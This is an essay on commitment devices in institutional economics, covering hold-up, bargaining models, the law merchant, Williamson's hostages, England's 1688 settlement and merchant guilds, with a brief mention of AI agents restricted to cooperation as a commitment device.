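# When Commitment Devices Help and When They Entrench Power: Evidence from Institutional Economics and What It Implies for AI-Enforced Agreements

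## What a commitment device is and how it changes a bargain

A commitment device is any arrangement that makes breaking a promise impossible, or worse for the person who made it than keeping it. In a mortgage, for example, a borrower who stops paying loses the house, so the bank lends on terms it would not offer on the borrower's word alone. Written contracts, pawned goods, deposits with a third party and a trader's reputation serve the same purpose. Institutional economists, who study how laws, courts and customs shape economic life, consider these devices one of the main reasons strangers can trade at all.

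Scholars disagree about who gains from commitment devices. Some cite cases such as England after 1688, when Parliament limited the Crown's financial powers, and conclude that binding promises restrain the powerful. Others argue that whoever writes the terms and runs the enforcement usually ends up with most of the gain, and sometimes with more power than before. The same disagreement now extends to AI-enforced agreements, in which an AI system interprets, monitors or carries out the terms, or software checks what an AI agent (a program that acts on a user's behalf) does. A simple bargain with round numbers shows the mechanism both sides have in mind.

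### The commitment problem

A buyer needs a custom machine part that is worth 100 to her and nothing to anyone else. The seller must spend 60 to make it, so the deal would leave the two of them 40 better off in total, a gain economists call the surplus.

Suppose the buyer and seller settle the price only after the seller has made the part. By then he has already spent 60, and no one else will buy the part. If they split its 100 value to the buyer equally, the seller receives 50 and loses 10. A seller who expects this won't make the part, and the two forgo the surplus of 40.

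The buyer would happily promise 80 in advance, but once the part exists she does better by offering 50, and the seller knows it. In a commitment problem like this one, a deal that would benefit both sides fails because one side would later gain by breaking it and the other knows this. When one party demands better terms after the other has made an investment worth little elsewhere, the problem is called hold-up. Watson and Wignall credit the first descriptions to Oliver Williamson in 1975 and 1977 and to Klein, Crawford and Alchian in 1978.

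An enforceable price makes the deal possible. Any price between 60 and 100 will do, because the seller then covers his cost and the buyer still pays less than the part is worth to her. If she refuses to pay, a court makes her, so the buyer needs to be able to lose a lawsuit. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling (1956) noticed that textbooks list a "right" to be sued among the legal privileges of corporations. He explained that a firm would want this right because nobody lends to, or works for, a firm that cannot bind itself to pay.

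A contract can't always solve the hold-up problem. *The Hold-Up Problem and Incomplete Contracts* (Schmitz 2001), a survey of the theory, shows that the outcome depends largely on what a court can verify. If the court can verify the seller's effort, the parties can write it into the contract. If only the buyer and seller can observe it, they must rely on cruder terms, and a seller who skimps on quality may still be paid. The survey also reports that if the seller's unverifiable effort raises the part's value to the buyer, and the two will always renegotiate to avoid a wasteful outcome and share the gain, then no contract, however elaborate, brings out the right amount of effort, and they do as well without one.

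People are also less ruthless than the example assumes. In *Promises, Threats and Fairness* (2004), Ellingsen and Johannesson ran almost exactly this bargain with business and economics students in Stockholm. A seller could spend 60 kronor (about eight dollars) to create 100. The buyer then proposed a split. If the seller rejected it, neither got any of the 100, and the seller lost the 60 he had spent. Each student played once, anonymously. If everyone cared only about money, buyers would offer next to nothing and no seller would invest. In two of the three versions, one side could first send a non-binding written message.

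| Who could send a message | Pairs | Sellers who invested | Average offer to the seller (kronor) | Investing seller's average profit (kronor) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 40 | 35% | 48.6 | −12.9 |
| The seller | 33 | 64% | 63.3 | −6.4 |
| The buyer | 30 | 53% | 70.0 | +8.8 |

Without communication, about a third of sellers still invested, and the most common offer was 80, which splits the surplus equally. These sellers lost money on average, so hold-up was a real problem, though a smaller one than theory predicts. Investment rose when either buyers or sellers could send messages, but the samples were tiny and only the rise under seller messages was statistically significant. When buyers could send messages, ten of the sixteen investments followed an explicit promise, and the buyers kept all ten. When sellers could, nine threatened to reject any offer below their figure. Five buyers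 ignored the threat, and only one of those five sellers carried it out. Ellingsen and Johannesson suggest that a fair-minded buyer finds a fair promise easy to keep, whereas a seller who carries out a threat destroys the whole 100 and ends up at minus 60. If they are right, threats need outside enforcement more than promises do. *Is There a Hold‐up Problem?* (Ellingsen and Johannesson, 2004) reports a second experiment, in which both sides named their shares at the same time, and investment was again low without communication.

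### Who gets the 40

An enforceable price settles whether the seller makes the part, but not how the buyer and seller divide the gain. At a price of 80, each gains 20. If the buyer can dictate a price of 60, she gains 40 and the seller breaks even. The total surplus is 40 in both cases.

The standard tool for predicting the division comes from the mathematician John Nash. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, imagined two rational people of equal bargaining skill who know each other's preferences, and laid down a few conditions that a reasonable agreement should meet: for instance, that no other available deal would make both of them better off. He proved that only one outcome meets them all, the one that maximises the product of the two parties' gains over having no agreement. When they can pay each other in money, this means an equal money gain for each. In a more general form that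 also allows for unequal skill:

*a party's payoff = its outside option + its share × (total value of the deal − both outside options)*

An outside option is what a party would get by refusing the deal or leaving it. Nash assumes that the parties bargain with equal skill, so each gets the value of its outside option plus half of the remaining surplus. Suppose a good costs the seller 60 and is worth 100 to the buyer, so the deal creates a surplus of 40. If the seller could instead earn 15 from repair work and the buyer has no alternative, the seller gets 15 plus half of the remaining 25, for a total of 27.5. The buyer gets 12.5, and the price is 87.5.

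The same formula reproduces the hold-up. Once the seller has spent his 60, his payoff without a deal is −60, and an agreement is worth 100 more to the pair than no agreement. He gets half of that gain, so his payoff is −60 + 50, or −10. An enforceable price works because it lets the two bargain before he spends the money, when he can still walk away without a loss.

A party's share of the gain can also depend on its patience. *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) reviews models in which two people take turns making offers and dislike delay. In the simplest of these, when offers follow each other quickly, a party's share equals the other side's discount rate (the rate at which a person marks down money that comes later) divided by the sum of the two rates. A seller who marks down the future at 15% a year, facing a buyer who does so at 5%, gets a quarter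 of the 40. Poverty tends to make people impatient, so this is one way need leads to bad terms.

The other refinement concerns the 15. In the models that Binmore and colleagues review, an option that the seller can take only by walking out for good changes nothing unless it beats what he would get by staying. He expects 20 from an even split, so he would not leave for 15, and the split stays at 20 each. If the option were worth 25, he would get 25 and the buyer would get the remaining 15. The answer of 27.5 fits cases where the seller receives the repair money while the talks continue, or where some accident might end the talks and leave him with it. Binmore and colleagues warn that small changes in the rules of the bargaining can overturn these results. Still, a slightly better alternative may not help a weak party, while a much better one may help a great deal.

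### Tying one's own hands

So far the device has helped both sides, but Schelling's essay is mostly about the parts of bargaining in which more for one side means less for the other. There, he argued, "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself."

His example is a house worth $20,000 to a buyer who would like to pay $16,000. If she just says "I won't go higher," the seller has no reason to believe her. So she makes an enforceable bet with a third person, under which she forfeits $5,000 if she pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost her over $21,000 in all, more than the house is worth to her. She shows the seller the bet, and he can take $16,000 or keep the house.

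The same tactic works for the machine part. Before the seller spends anything, the buyer bets 40 that she will not pay more than 62. If she then paid 63, she would also lose the bet and be out 103 for something worth 100. The seller can now either sell at 62 and gain 2, or refuse and gain nothing. If the seller accepts, the buyer keeps 38. The bet creates no surplus, but compared with an even split, it moves 18 from the seller to the buyer.

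Schelling found that negotiators in ordinary institutions also gain from having less freedom to concede. Union leaders stir up their members before wage talks so that the employer can see the leaders would lose their posts if they settled for less than they demanded. A government's negotiators point to a law that the legislature will not meet in time to change.

This tactic can fail in three ways. First, both sides may try it at once. If the seller has meanwhile bound himself to 98, no price satisfies both commitments and the 40 is lost. Binmore and colleagues cite a 1982 model by Vincent Crawford in which such deadlocks happen with some probability, and a larger penalty for backing down does not necessarily make them rarer. Second, the person who took the buyer's bet may agree to release her. That person collects only if she breaks her commitment, which she will not do, so a small payment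 from the seller is enough. Schelling's remedy was a third party who is hard to reach, or an institution that depends on its reputation for never renegotiating. Third, the tactic may be unavailable, because whether people can bind themselves depends on who they are, where they live and what the law allows.

*The (No) Value of Commitment* (2025) gives the general insight behind the textbook result, which is that the power to commit is worth having because a party can always commit to whatever it would have done anyway. That reasoning covers only the party who holds the power, so it does not show that commitment benefits the seller who gets 2.

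### When alternatives change after signing

A promise also binds when circumstances change, and either side may then bear the cost. Suppose the seller has signed at 80, for a gain of 20. Before he starts, another customer offers him a job with a profit of 35, and he has time for only one. He would take the new job if he were free to, so the contract leaves him 15 worse off.

That loss is not a defect in the contract, because the part is worth 40 in total, including the buyer's 20, and the other job is worth only 35. If the other job brought 50 instead, the pair would gain 10 from his dropping the part. Under an ordinary contract they can agree to this, because the buyer would release him for anything above 20 and he would pay up to 30. Under a device that nobody can undo, they cannot make that deal and lose the 10.

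The freedom to renegotiate saves the 10 in the earlier example, but it can also weaken the original promise. Schmitz's survey describes contracts that work only because the parties fear a wasteful outcome, such as no trade at all, if either of them cheats. If they know they would renegotiate to avoid that outcome, they have no reason to fear it.

A recent study of an online marketplace shows a device creating surplus, shifting its division and binding a party against later alternatives, all in one market. Kuno (2026), in *Buyer Commitment in Bilateral Bargaining*, examined 12,451 listings of one used iPhone model on Mercari, Japan's largest marketplace for second-hand goods between individuals. Buyers there haggled in public comments, and nothing obliged them to pay after the seller had accepted their offer. In 37.4% of accepted offers the buyer who had made the offer did not complete the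 purchase. Some buyers wrote that they would pay immediately. Sellers were 26.8 percentage points likelier to accept those offers than others asking for the same discount. Put differently, the pledge was worth as much to a buyer as asking for a discount smaller by nearly 20 percent of the list price. Buyers who gave the pledge walked away less often, by 8.9 points. (They were probably keener buyers to begin with, and Kuno's model has keener buyers choosing to commit.)

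Kuno then simulated a rule that barred buyers from searching while they negotiated. Total welfare rose by 137.7 yen per listing, about 1% of the average list price, because delays and walkaways vanished. Sellers gained on average, and the platform gained a little. Buyers lost at every level of willingness to pay, because they could no longer look for a better offer and because sellers, no longer at risk of buyers walking away, raised their list prices. The model was fitted to a single product, so the exact yen figures deserve little trust. The more useful finding is that a pledge that helps the buyer who volunteers it can hurt buyers as a group when all of them have to make it.

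### Why the other side must see it

The seller of the machine part spends his 60 because he expects the court to act. If he doubts that, the contract is worthless to him even if the court would have acted. Schelling made the same point about the bet on the house. Unless the seller can see and understand the bet, the buyer has given up flexibility without gaining anything.

Li (2026), in *Hidden Commitment Power is Powerless*, works out how much a hidden commitment is worth by modelling borrowers who differ in what a court could seize from them, a difference the investor cannot see. For example, in Li's model a borrower with assets of 0.75 whose wealth is public can credibly offer an interest rate of one half, attracts an investment of 0.5 and earns 0.25. A borrower with public assets of 0.3125 can credibly offer only a quarter, attracts 0.25 and earns 0.1875. If their assets are private,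 both earn 0.1875. The richer borrower cannot profit from his greater reliability, because a poorer one would copy any offer that signalled it and then default. The proof relies on an assumption, standard in this literature, about how investors interpret unexpected offers. Li concludes that if credit ratings put borrowers into bands, each borrows on terms that suit the weakest member of the band.

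The same issue arises when the device is software. Ao and Wu (2026), in *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand*, model people who send AI agents to deal with each other in a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which both sides do well by cooperating but each does better still by cheating a cooperator. Each user picks either an agent that can only cooperate or an unrestricted one. People who are willing to cooperate with a cooperator do so when they can see the restriction. If they often fail to notice it, it has much less effect on them, but the user still can't cheat. Visibility also lets selfish people take advantage of the restricted agents, which in the model drives those agents out of use over time. If people may refuse to deal after seeing the other's agent, it becomes stable for everyone to use restricted agents and refuse to deal with the rest, though other outcomes remain possible.

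Commitment devices differ in what the promiser stands to lose and in who decides whether the promise was broken. A hostage is something of value that one side puts at the other's mercy. Hostages were once people, but in Williamson's modern usage they are assets. Reputation puts future business at risk, and other customers are the judges. A court awards damages after a trial. In many countries, a notary can draw up an executable deed, which a creditor can enforce without first winning a trial. An escrow agent holds money or goods until the parties meet agreed conditions. A program, such as a smart contract on a blockchain, makes the agreed transfer automatically. The enforcer is the person, body or software that decides whether a party kept a promise and imposes the consequence.

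### Helping and entrenching

A commitment device can "work" in two senses, and much of the disagreement among economists comes from confusing them. A device helps a party if that party ends up better off with it than without it, after counting everything the party gave up. It entrenches a party if it makes an existing advantage larger or longer-lasting, which affects the position from which people bargain next time. It can do this by worsening other people's outside options, shutting out rivals or making the rules hard to change.

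A commitment device can help one party and also entrench the other's power over him. The seller in the earlier example earns 15 a year from repairs. If that income counts in the bargaining, as it did in the first calculation, enforceable contracts let him make the part and get 27.5 instead. But while he makes the part, his repair customers find somebody else. When the contract comes up for renewal, he has nothing to fall back on, and an even split of the 40 gives him 20. He is still 5 better off than he would be without enforceable contracts, so the device has helped him in both years. But the buyer's gain has grown from 12.5 to 20 because he has lost his alternative. If she later becomes able to dictate the price, she can push it down to 60, which leaves him a gain of zero, well below the 15 he used to earn from repairs.

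A commitment device can also hurt someone without entrenching anyone's power. The seller who signed at 80 and then had to turn down a job worth 35 was worse off for having signed. But the buyer's hold on him ended when he delivered the part, and he went into his next negotiation with as much bargaining power as before.

Entrenchment is harder to measure than the benefits of a commitment device because it appears in later bargains, sometimes those of people who signed nothing. A party's consent is weaker evidence against entrenchment than it seems, because the seller in the renewal example would sign again, even knowing the consequences, if the alternative were a world without contracts.

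The weaker party is sometimes safer without a commitment device. Schelling's example is the secret ballot. A voter who cannot prove how she voted cannot make a binding promise about it. This makes it harder for her to sell her vote, but it also protects her from anyone who wants to threaten her into voting his way.

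## The view that binding promises protect the weaker party

Many institutional economists think weaker parties suffer most when promises can't be enforced. A strong party can then take what it wants, or agree to a price and pay half. It also has guards, money and friends to make other people keep their word. A weak party can only refuse to deal, so it loses trades that would have left both sides better off. On this account, a court or a bond adds little to the power of the strong but gives the weak a way to make a stronger party pay what it owes. A voter is safer because she can't bind herself to sell her vote, but these economists would call her an exception.

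Leeson (2007), in *Trading with Bandits*, describes trade between middlemen and weaker producers in late precolonial west central Africa, where no government ruled over both. Stealing goods cost the middlemen less than buying them. The producers used credit to make plunder less attractive than trade, and demanded tribute as a risk premium. Some trade therefore survived without courts, so the case for enforcement depends on how much more trade there would be, and on what terms, if the stronger party could bind itself.

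### A judge without police

A medieval merchant could sell bad cloth at a fair, leave before the buyer noticed and never come back, and no court in the buyer's town could punish him. *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade* (Milgrom, North and Weingast, 1990) models how a judge who could neither jail anyone nor seize goods might still keep such merchants honest. The model is based on the law merchant, the commercial rules that traders developed for themselves and that judges, often merchants too, applied.

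Each trade in the model is a Prisoner's Dilemma. If both merchants are honest, each earns 1. A merchant who cheats an honest partner earns more than 1, but the partner loses more than the cheater gains. No two merchants meet twice, and nobody can see how anyone else has behaved, so everyone cheats. If all merchants knew each other's records, they could boycott cheaters without needing a judge, but learning those records is expensive in a large community.

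The judge gives merchants an inexpensive way to check each other's records. Before a trade, each merchant can pay him a fee to learn whether the other has an unpaid judgment. A merchant whose partner cheats him can complain, at a cost, but only if he paid for the query beforehand. Without that rule, each merchant would save the fee and leave the checking to others. If the complaint is sound, the judge awards damages, but he can't force the cheat to pay. He can only record that the cheat hasn't paid and tell the next merchant who asks. Merchants won't deal honestly with anyone who has an unpaid judgment.

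A cheat will pay the damages if they cost him no more than the profit he expects from all his later trades:

*cost of paying the judgment ≤ (1 − query fee) × δ / (1 − δ)*

Here δ is the weight he gives to a profit in the next period compared with the same profit now. Paying the damages must also cost him at least what he gained by cheating, and the victim must receive at least what it cost to complain.

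In one example from Milgrom and colleagues, an honest trade earns 1 and cheating earns 7. The query fee is 1/3, a complaint costs 3, half of any payment is lost before it reaches the victim, and the discount factor δ is 0.9. Each future honest trade earns two-thirds after the fee, and the discounted total is nine times that, so future trade is worth 6 to the cheat. Damages of 6 cancel his extra gain from cheating (7 − 1), and he is just willing to pay them to keep trading. The victim receives 3, which covers only the complaint. If δ were 0.8, future trade would be worth only about 2.7, and he would keep the 7 and give up future trade. Because the award does not cover a cheated merchant's loss, merchants in this example are protected by deterrence.

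The merchants in the model are all alike, so the model doesn't directly show that the weak gain most. Its conditions suggest two ways they might gain less. A pedlar can't use the judge if his profit on a trade is smaller than the query fee, and a boycott deters only people who need to come back. Milgrom and colleagues make a similar point about small fairs, where a merchant could cheat once and then return to the great fairs of Champagne with his standing intact.

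The judge has power of his own, because merchants depend on his records. He could threaten to report a false judgment against an honest merchant unless the merchant bribes him. Milgrom and colleagues prove that the system can survive this threat if every merchant expects one payment to bring endless further demands. The merchant then prefers to skip a single trade rather than pay, and the judge loses his fee. But this works only when cheating isn't too profitable, and the example above is just outside the limit. In that example, a merchant could pay a small bribe, cheat his partner and leave for good, which earns him about 6.7 minus the bribe. Refusing and trading honestly later is worth 6, so he would pay any bribe below about 0.7. Milgrom and colleagues think it is even harder to stop a cheat from paying the judge to hide a real judgment, and they leave that case unsolved.

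Historians also dispute how well the model fits the Champagne fairs, the centre of European international trade around 1200. Edwards and Ogilvie (2012), in *What Lessons for Economic Development Can We Draw from the Champagne Fairs?*, concluded that public authorities, not private judges, enforced contracts there, and that the fairs rose and declined with those authorities' policies. Milgrom and colleagues had already noted that the fairs controlled who entered and locked up merchants caught cheating. The fairs are therefore better evidence that long-distance trade needs enforcement than that merchants can supply it themselves. Whether merchants can do so matters more for merchant guilds, whose record is more contested.

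### Why giving a hostage can earn better terms

Where no judge is available, one party can offer a hostage instead. Oliver Williamson made this argument in a 1983 article, *Credible Commitments*, and reworked it in *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (1985). In the book's model, a buyer orders a component before she knows what it will be worth to her, and she may cancel after the supplier has paid for special tooling.

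This example uses invented numbers that fit his formulas. A supplier can make the component on ordinary machines for 60, or spend 10 on tooling that is useless for anything else and then make it for 30. The component will turn out to be worth anything from 0 to 100 to the buyer, with every value equally likely. Suppliers compete, so each charges the price at which it expects to break even.

| Arrangement | Price | How often the buyer takes delivery | Buyer's average gain |
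|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary machines | 60 | 40% | 8 |
| Special tooling, no hostage | 50 | 50% | 12.5 |
| Special tooling, hostage worth 10 | 40 | 70% | 14.5 |

Without a hostage, the supplier sells only half the time, so it must earn 20 above production cost on each sale to recover the 10 it spent on tooling. With a hostage worth 10, which it keeps if the buyer cancels, it can charge 40 and still recover the tooling cost. The buyer then takes delivery whenever the component is worth more than 30 to her, because cancelling would lose her 10. The component costs 30 to make, so she buys it whenever it is worth more to her than it costs to produce. She loses the hostage three times in ten but is still better off on average for having offered it.

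The danger is that the supplier will provoke a cancellation and keep the hostage. Williamson illustrates this with a king who loves two daughters equally and must send one abroad as a hostage. He should send the ugly one, because her captor will be less tempted to keep her. This works if the hostage is only meant to show that the king is reliable, but it works badly if the hostage must also cover the supplier's loss. In the example, a hostage worth 10 to the buyer and nothing to the supplier lowers the price only to about 45.5, and the buyer's average gain falls to about 10.8, less than if she had offered no hostage.

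Under Williamson's reasoning, a buyer with nothing to pledge pays 50, while a rival who has something to pledge pays 40. He defends the gap as the price of the extra risk, and criticises laws that treat such differences as unfair discrimination. But the gap means that hostages favour people who already own something worth seizing. The buyer who pledges gets the entire gain only because suppliers compete. If one supplier faced many buyers, it could hold the price near 50 and keep the difference.

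A strong party can also be the one that puts its assets at risk. Williamson considers a mining company in a remote place before the age of cars. A house there is worth little to a worker the mine has laid off, so workers who had to build their own would demand higher wages. He expects the company to build the houses and offer leases that bind it for years but let workers leave easily. Real company towns had a terrible reputation, which he thinks is partly because critics compared them with ordinary towns instead of with other ways of housing miners in a wilderness. But he concedes that workers rarely bargain over the whole contract and instead trust vague assurances and discover the hazards later. He says his assumption that both parties are hard-headed fits dealings between firms better than it fits employment.

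### England before and after 1688

A ruler is harder to bind than a merchant or a mining company because he controls the soldiers and often the courts. *Constitutions and Commitment* (North and Weingast 1989) made England the standard example of how a ruler can be bound.

The Stuart kings, who ruled from 1603, spent more than they collected. They sold royal land, which lowered the next year's income, and they borrowed by force. In 1617 James I raised about £96,000 in London for one year at 10%. A year later he paid the interest but kept the principal and demanded a renewal. He demanded another each year after that, without paying interest. In 1624 the Crown cut the rate to 8%, and the lenders got their money back only in 1628. The forced loans of 1604, 1611 and 1625 were not repaid on time either. When the Crown demanded another loan in 1626, leading refusers went to prison or faced conscription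 for service abroad. In 1640 the government seized £130,000 of bullion that merchants had stored in the Tower of London, and many of them went bankrupt. In 1672 the government stopped payment on more than a million pounds of debt.

Lenders could not rely on the courts to make the Crown repay them, because the kings dismissed chief justices who ruled against them, and the Star Chamber, a royal court, could overturn judgments against the Crown. The kings also hurt their own finances by breaking promises. James I offered the title of baronet for £1,095 and promised to sell only a fixed number. He broke that promise, and by 1622 the price had fallen to £220. By the 1630s the Crown could not borrow at all, in London or abroad.

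A king who wants to borrow again has a reason to repay, so reputation might have been enough to protect lenders. North and Weingast explain that war weakened this incentive. A king who may lose his throne this year cares little about next year's credit, so his discount factor (δ in the law merchant model) drops just when he most needs money. Rulers also defaulted when they found other lenders. Edward I confiscated the wealth of England's Jews once Italian merchants had begun to operate on a larger scale.

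After Parliament's leaders drove out James II in the Glorious Revolution of 1688, Parliament gave the crown to William and Mary on new terms. Only Parliament could raise new taxes, and it could audit the government's spending. The Crown needed Parliament's consent to change the terms of a loan and could no longer dismiss judges at will. Parliament reserved a new tax for the interest on each long-term loan, and in 1698 it added a fund to cover any shortfall. In 1694 it let a group of lenders incorporate as the Bank of England, which managed the government's loans. If the government had not paid the Bank its interest, the Bank would have had to stop payment, so the government could hardly default on old loans and still draw on new ones.

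North and Weingast argue that this bargain enforced itself. William knew that Parliament's side had already removed two kings, and in return for accepting limits he got enough tax revenue to fight France. Parliament had less room to plunder than the Stuarts had had, because only the Crown could propose spending, only Parliament could approve it, and independent courts stood in the way of both. North and Weingast support their case with these figures:

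| Year | Government spending (£ million) | Government debt (£ million) | Interest on new borrowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1688 | 1.8 | 1.0 | 6–30%, small short-term loans only |
| 1695 | 6.2 | 8.4 | 14% and 8% on long-term loans of 1694 |
| 1697 | 7.9 | 16.7 | 6.3% |
| 1720 | 6.0 | 54.0 | 5% (1721) |
| 1730 | 5.6 | 51.4 | 3% (1731) |

Debt grew from 2 or 3% of national income to about 40% in nine years, and prices rose only modestly. North and Weingast reason that when a borrower takes on far more debt at lower interest rates, lenders must see less risk. They also describe a boom in private finance over the same period, with trading in short-dated securities rising from about £300,000 a year in the early 1690s to £11 million by the early 1710s.

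### What the critics found

Interest rates fell slowly, though. In 1693, four years into the new constitution, the government still paid 14%, and it did not borrow at 3% until the 1730s. Sussman and Yafeh (2006), in *Institutional reforms, financial development and sovereign debt Britain 1690-1790*, found that rates stayed high and volatile for four decades after the Revolution, partly because of wars and instability. British rates moved with Dutch ones, which suggests shared causes. They were also no lower than those of European states that protected property less. In *Constitutions and Commitment*, a working paper that borrows North and Weingast's title, Sussman and Yafeh reported that the extra interest lenders demanded for risk even rose in the decades after 1688.

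North and Weingast can explain the slow fall in rates, since they thought lenders would come to trust the new arrangements with experience. Lenders who remembered 1672 had good reason to be cautious. The comparison with other states is harder to explain, because it suggests that a government could get the same rates without a constitution like England's.

Gregory Clark, an economic historian, looked for the effect in private markets. If property had become much safer in 1688, people should have accepted lower returns on capital afterwards. He reported in 1996 that real returns did not change significantly. In the "Institutions" chapter of *A Farewell to Alms* (2007), he argues that English property had been secure for centuries. The real price of English farmland barely moved from decade to decade between 1200 and 1349. Land prices do fall when property is in danger. Near Ghent, where armies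 fought in the 1580s, land fell to less than a fifth of its value in the 1550s. North and Weingast had admitted that there is hardly any data on private interest rates before 1688. Clark's evidence is a serious problem for their wider claim about private property, but a smaller one for their claim about lending to the Crown, where the Stuarts had done most of their defaulting.

The growth of the debt is North and Weingast's best evidence, but Clark attributes the borrowing to the state's new power to tax. At 5%, interest on the £54 million that the government owed in 1720 would have come to £2.7 million a year, more than everything the Crown spent in 1688. Even an honest Stuart king could not have paid that on his old income. North and Weingast would count the taxes as part of the commitment, because Parliament granted them only after it had gained control over how the money was used. Both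 accounts fit the totals. Distinguishing them would require evidence from a state that gained only the taxes or only the limits on its ruler.

Even limits on government may have protected lenders only some of the time. Stasavage (2002), in *Credible commitment in early modern Europe*, argues from eighteenth-century England and France that whether giving several bodies a veto makes a government's promises more credible depends on which interests the parties represent, whether lenders can join a coalition with people who care about other issues, and who manages the debt. Landowners who pay taxes and investors who collect interest want different things, so a Parliament controlled by landowners hostile to the debt would have had a veto but no wish to use it for the investors.

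Cox (2012) sets out the critics' case in *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?* but still defends 1688 as a turning point, based on a different set of reforms. Ogilvie and Carus (2014), however, conclude in *Institutions and Economic Growth in Historical Perspective* that 1688 brought no sudden start to secure property or growth, and that parliaments of wealth holders have not always been good for growth. The claim that has held up best is narrower. Once Parliament controlled taxes and loans, the English state could borrow on a scale that the Stuarts never managed, though cheap borrowing followed only decades later.

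### Who was protected and who paid

The Stuarts' lenders were weak compared with the king, though not compared with other people, and after 1688 they were safer. North and Weingast write that Parliament represented wealth holders and that the new institutions greatly increased their control over the government. That control protected lenders, because the people who held the debt, or others like them, could now veto a default.

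Taxpayers paid the interest. Clark estimates that taxes, including church tithes, took about 6% of English income before 1689 and 14% between 1689 and 1800. Government spending averaged 2.2% of national income from 1600 to 1688, then quickly passed 10%, and almost all of it went on war. Excise and customs duties funded most of the interest on the loans that North and Weingast list, and a 1728 loan relied on a duty on coal. Such duties raise prices for everyone who buys the goods. Most of those buyers could not vote, because the franchise was largely tied to property and excluded women.

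A forced loan that the king doesn't repay is also a tax on a few rich people who had no say in it. In part, then, the settlement of 1688 moved the cost of war from people the king could threaten to a much larger group that Parliament could tax. The larger group may still have gained overall. Predictable taxes do less damage than sudden seizures, and North and Weingast think the financial system that grew up around the debt paid for much of Britain's later expansion. Clark doubts this, citing an argument by the economic historian Jeffrey Williamson (not the Williamson of the hostage model) that the debt from the wars with France, which had reached nearly two and a half times national income by the 1820s, diverted capital from industry and slowed its growth. Neither side has figures for what a labourer without a vote gained or lost.

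### What would count against the view

If binding promises mainly protect the weaker party, people who could not previously sue or retaliate should make more deals, and on better terms, wherever a new commitment device appears. The improvement should be largest where the gap in power is widest. A strong party that binds itself should also benefit, for example through cheaper credit, though the English case suggests this may take decades. A device should help most when it puts the strong party's own assets or future business at risk, since a boycott does not deter someone who never needs to return.

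It would count against this view if a device led to more contracts while the weaker side's terms stayed the same or got worse, or if creditors used an enforcer against debtors every day and debtors could almost never use it against creditors. It would also count against the view if weaker parties avoided the device whenever they had a real choice, or if they signed and then found at the next renewal that their alternatives had gone. If the view is right, taxpayers should gain as well as lenders when a poor state gives foreign creditors control of its customs revenue in order to borrow.

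Whether commitment devices protect the weaker party is best judged by comparing what that party earned, what it paid and what alternatives it had before the device was introduced and some years after. A rise in the number of contracts is not enough, because economists who think the devices serve the strong expect it too. A weak party may sign a harsh contract that is still slightly better than none.

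## The view that commitment devices serve those who write and enforce them

Economists who think commitment devices serve the powerful mostly accept that enforceable promises make new deals possible. But they doubt that powerful people set up courts, guilds and charters for that purpose, or that much of the gain reaches anyone else.

The political scientist Jack Knight gave this view its general form in *Institutions and Social Conflict* (1992), where he argued that social institutions are a by-product of conflicts over who gets what. Each side pushes for rules that favour it, and the side that would lose less without a deal usually gets them. The rules may also make everyone richer, but nobody chose them for that reason. Moe, in *Power and Political Institutions*, similarly objects that theories of politics tend to treat institutions as forms of cooperation even when some people have forced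 them on others.

Suppose the buyer of the machine part could choose the rule for settling disputes. Under one rule the deal yields 40 and each side gets 20. Under another it yields 30, but she gets 25 of it. If she chooses alone, she takes the second rule, even though it reduces the total by 10.

The seller could offer to pay her for the better rule. If he gave her 8 of his 20, she would have 28 and he would have 12, so both would gain. According to the Coase theorem, named after the economist Ronald Coase, people who can bargain freely and enforce the result will reach an efficient deal, whoever holds the rights at the start. In the political version, societies end up with efficient institutions no matter who rules, because the people who gain from a better rule can compensate those who lose.

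### Nobody stands above the ruler

The economist Daron Acemoglu explained in *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?* (2003) why the prediction fails. The state can force a seller to honor a contract with a buyer, but nobody can force the people who control the state to keep their promises.

For example, a king's salt monopoly brings him 30 a year and costs his subjects 50. They offer him 40 a year to abolish it, which would leave each side 10 a year better off. If he keeps his power, he can take the 40 and bring back the monopoly a year later. If he hands over his power as a guarantee, his subjects can stop paying, because he can no longer force them to pay. Both sides can see this, so the monopoly stays and the country keeps losing 20 a year.

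On this account, a ruler's promises hold only when other people can hurt him, as Parliament's side could in 1688. Acemoglu's argument also suggests that a state can have excellent courts that do not constrain its rulers. The king can enforce his subjects' promises to him and to each other, and he decides which of their contracts his judges uphold, but his subjects cannot enforce his promises in the same way.

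*The Political Coase Theorem: Experimental Evidence* supports the claim that commitment is what matters. In this laboratory test, groups reached better outcomes when players had more ways to commit, even when some players had more of them than others, and even when using them meant redistributing political power. Unequal powers to commit therefore do more than redistribute money, contrary to what a crude version of the distributional view would predict. But one player can still receive most of the gain when the group does better.

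### Merchant guilds as protection

The best-known historical dispute between the two views is about merchant guilds, the associations of traders that dominated much of European commerce for several centuries after about 1000.

Greif, Milgrom and Weingast (1994) argued that guilds solved a commitment problem for rulers. A town gained if foreign merchants came, but once they arrived with their goods, its ruler could rob them or let others do so. In Boston, England, in about 1241, a Flemish merchant accused an English trader of not repaying a loan. English merchants broke into the Flemings' lodgings, beat the lender and five others, put them in the stocks and robbed the rest.

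A merchant can respond to seizure by staying away, but this threat weakens as trade grows. In an example with invented numbers, a ruler can seize goods worth 20 from any merchant and, like the cheat in the law merchant model, values all future years at nine times one year. When few merchants come, each pays 5 a year in tax, so driving one away costs the ruler 45. When many come, the last one adds only 1 a year in tax, worth 9 in total, so the ruler gains by seizing that merchant's goods. The ruler would have reason not to seize goods if all the merchants threatened to leave together.

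A boycott tends to unravel, though. Once most merchants stay away, the few who still come are worth 45 each again, so the ruler has good reason to treat them well, and merchants are tempted to break the boycott. A guild therefore needs to be able to punish its own members. *Securing Property Rights from the Grabbing Hand of the State*, a later book chapter by Greif, traces this power to the exclusive trading privileges that a guild usually had in its home town. A merchant who defied a boycott could lose his share of them, so the monopoly profits worked like one of Williamson's hostages. Under Flemish rules of 1240, the other merchants would no longer let an offender sell, lodge or eat with them.

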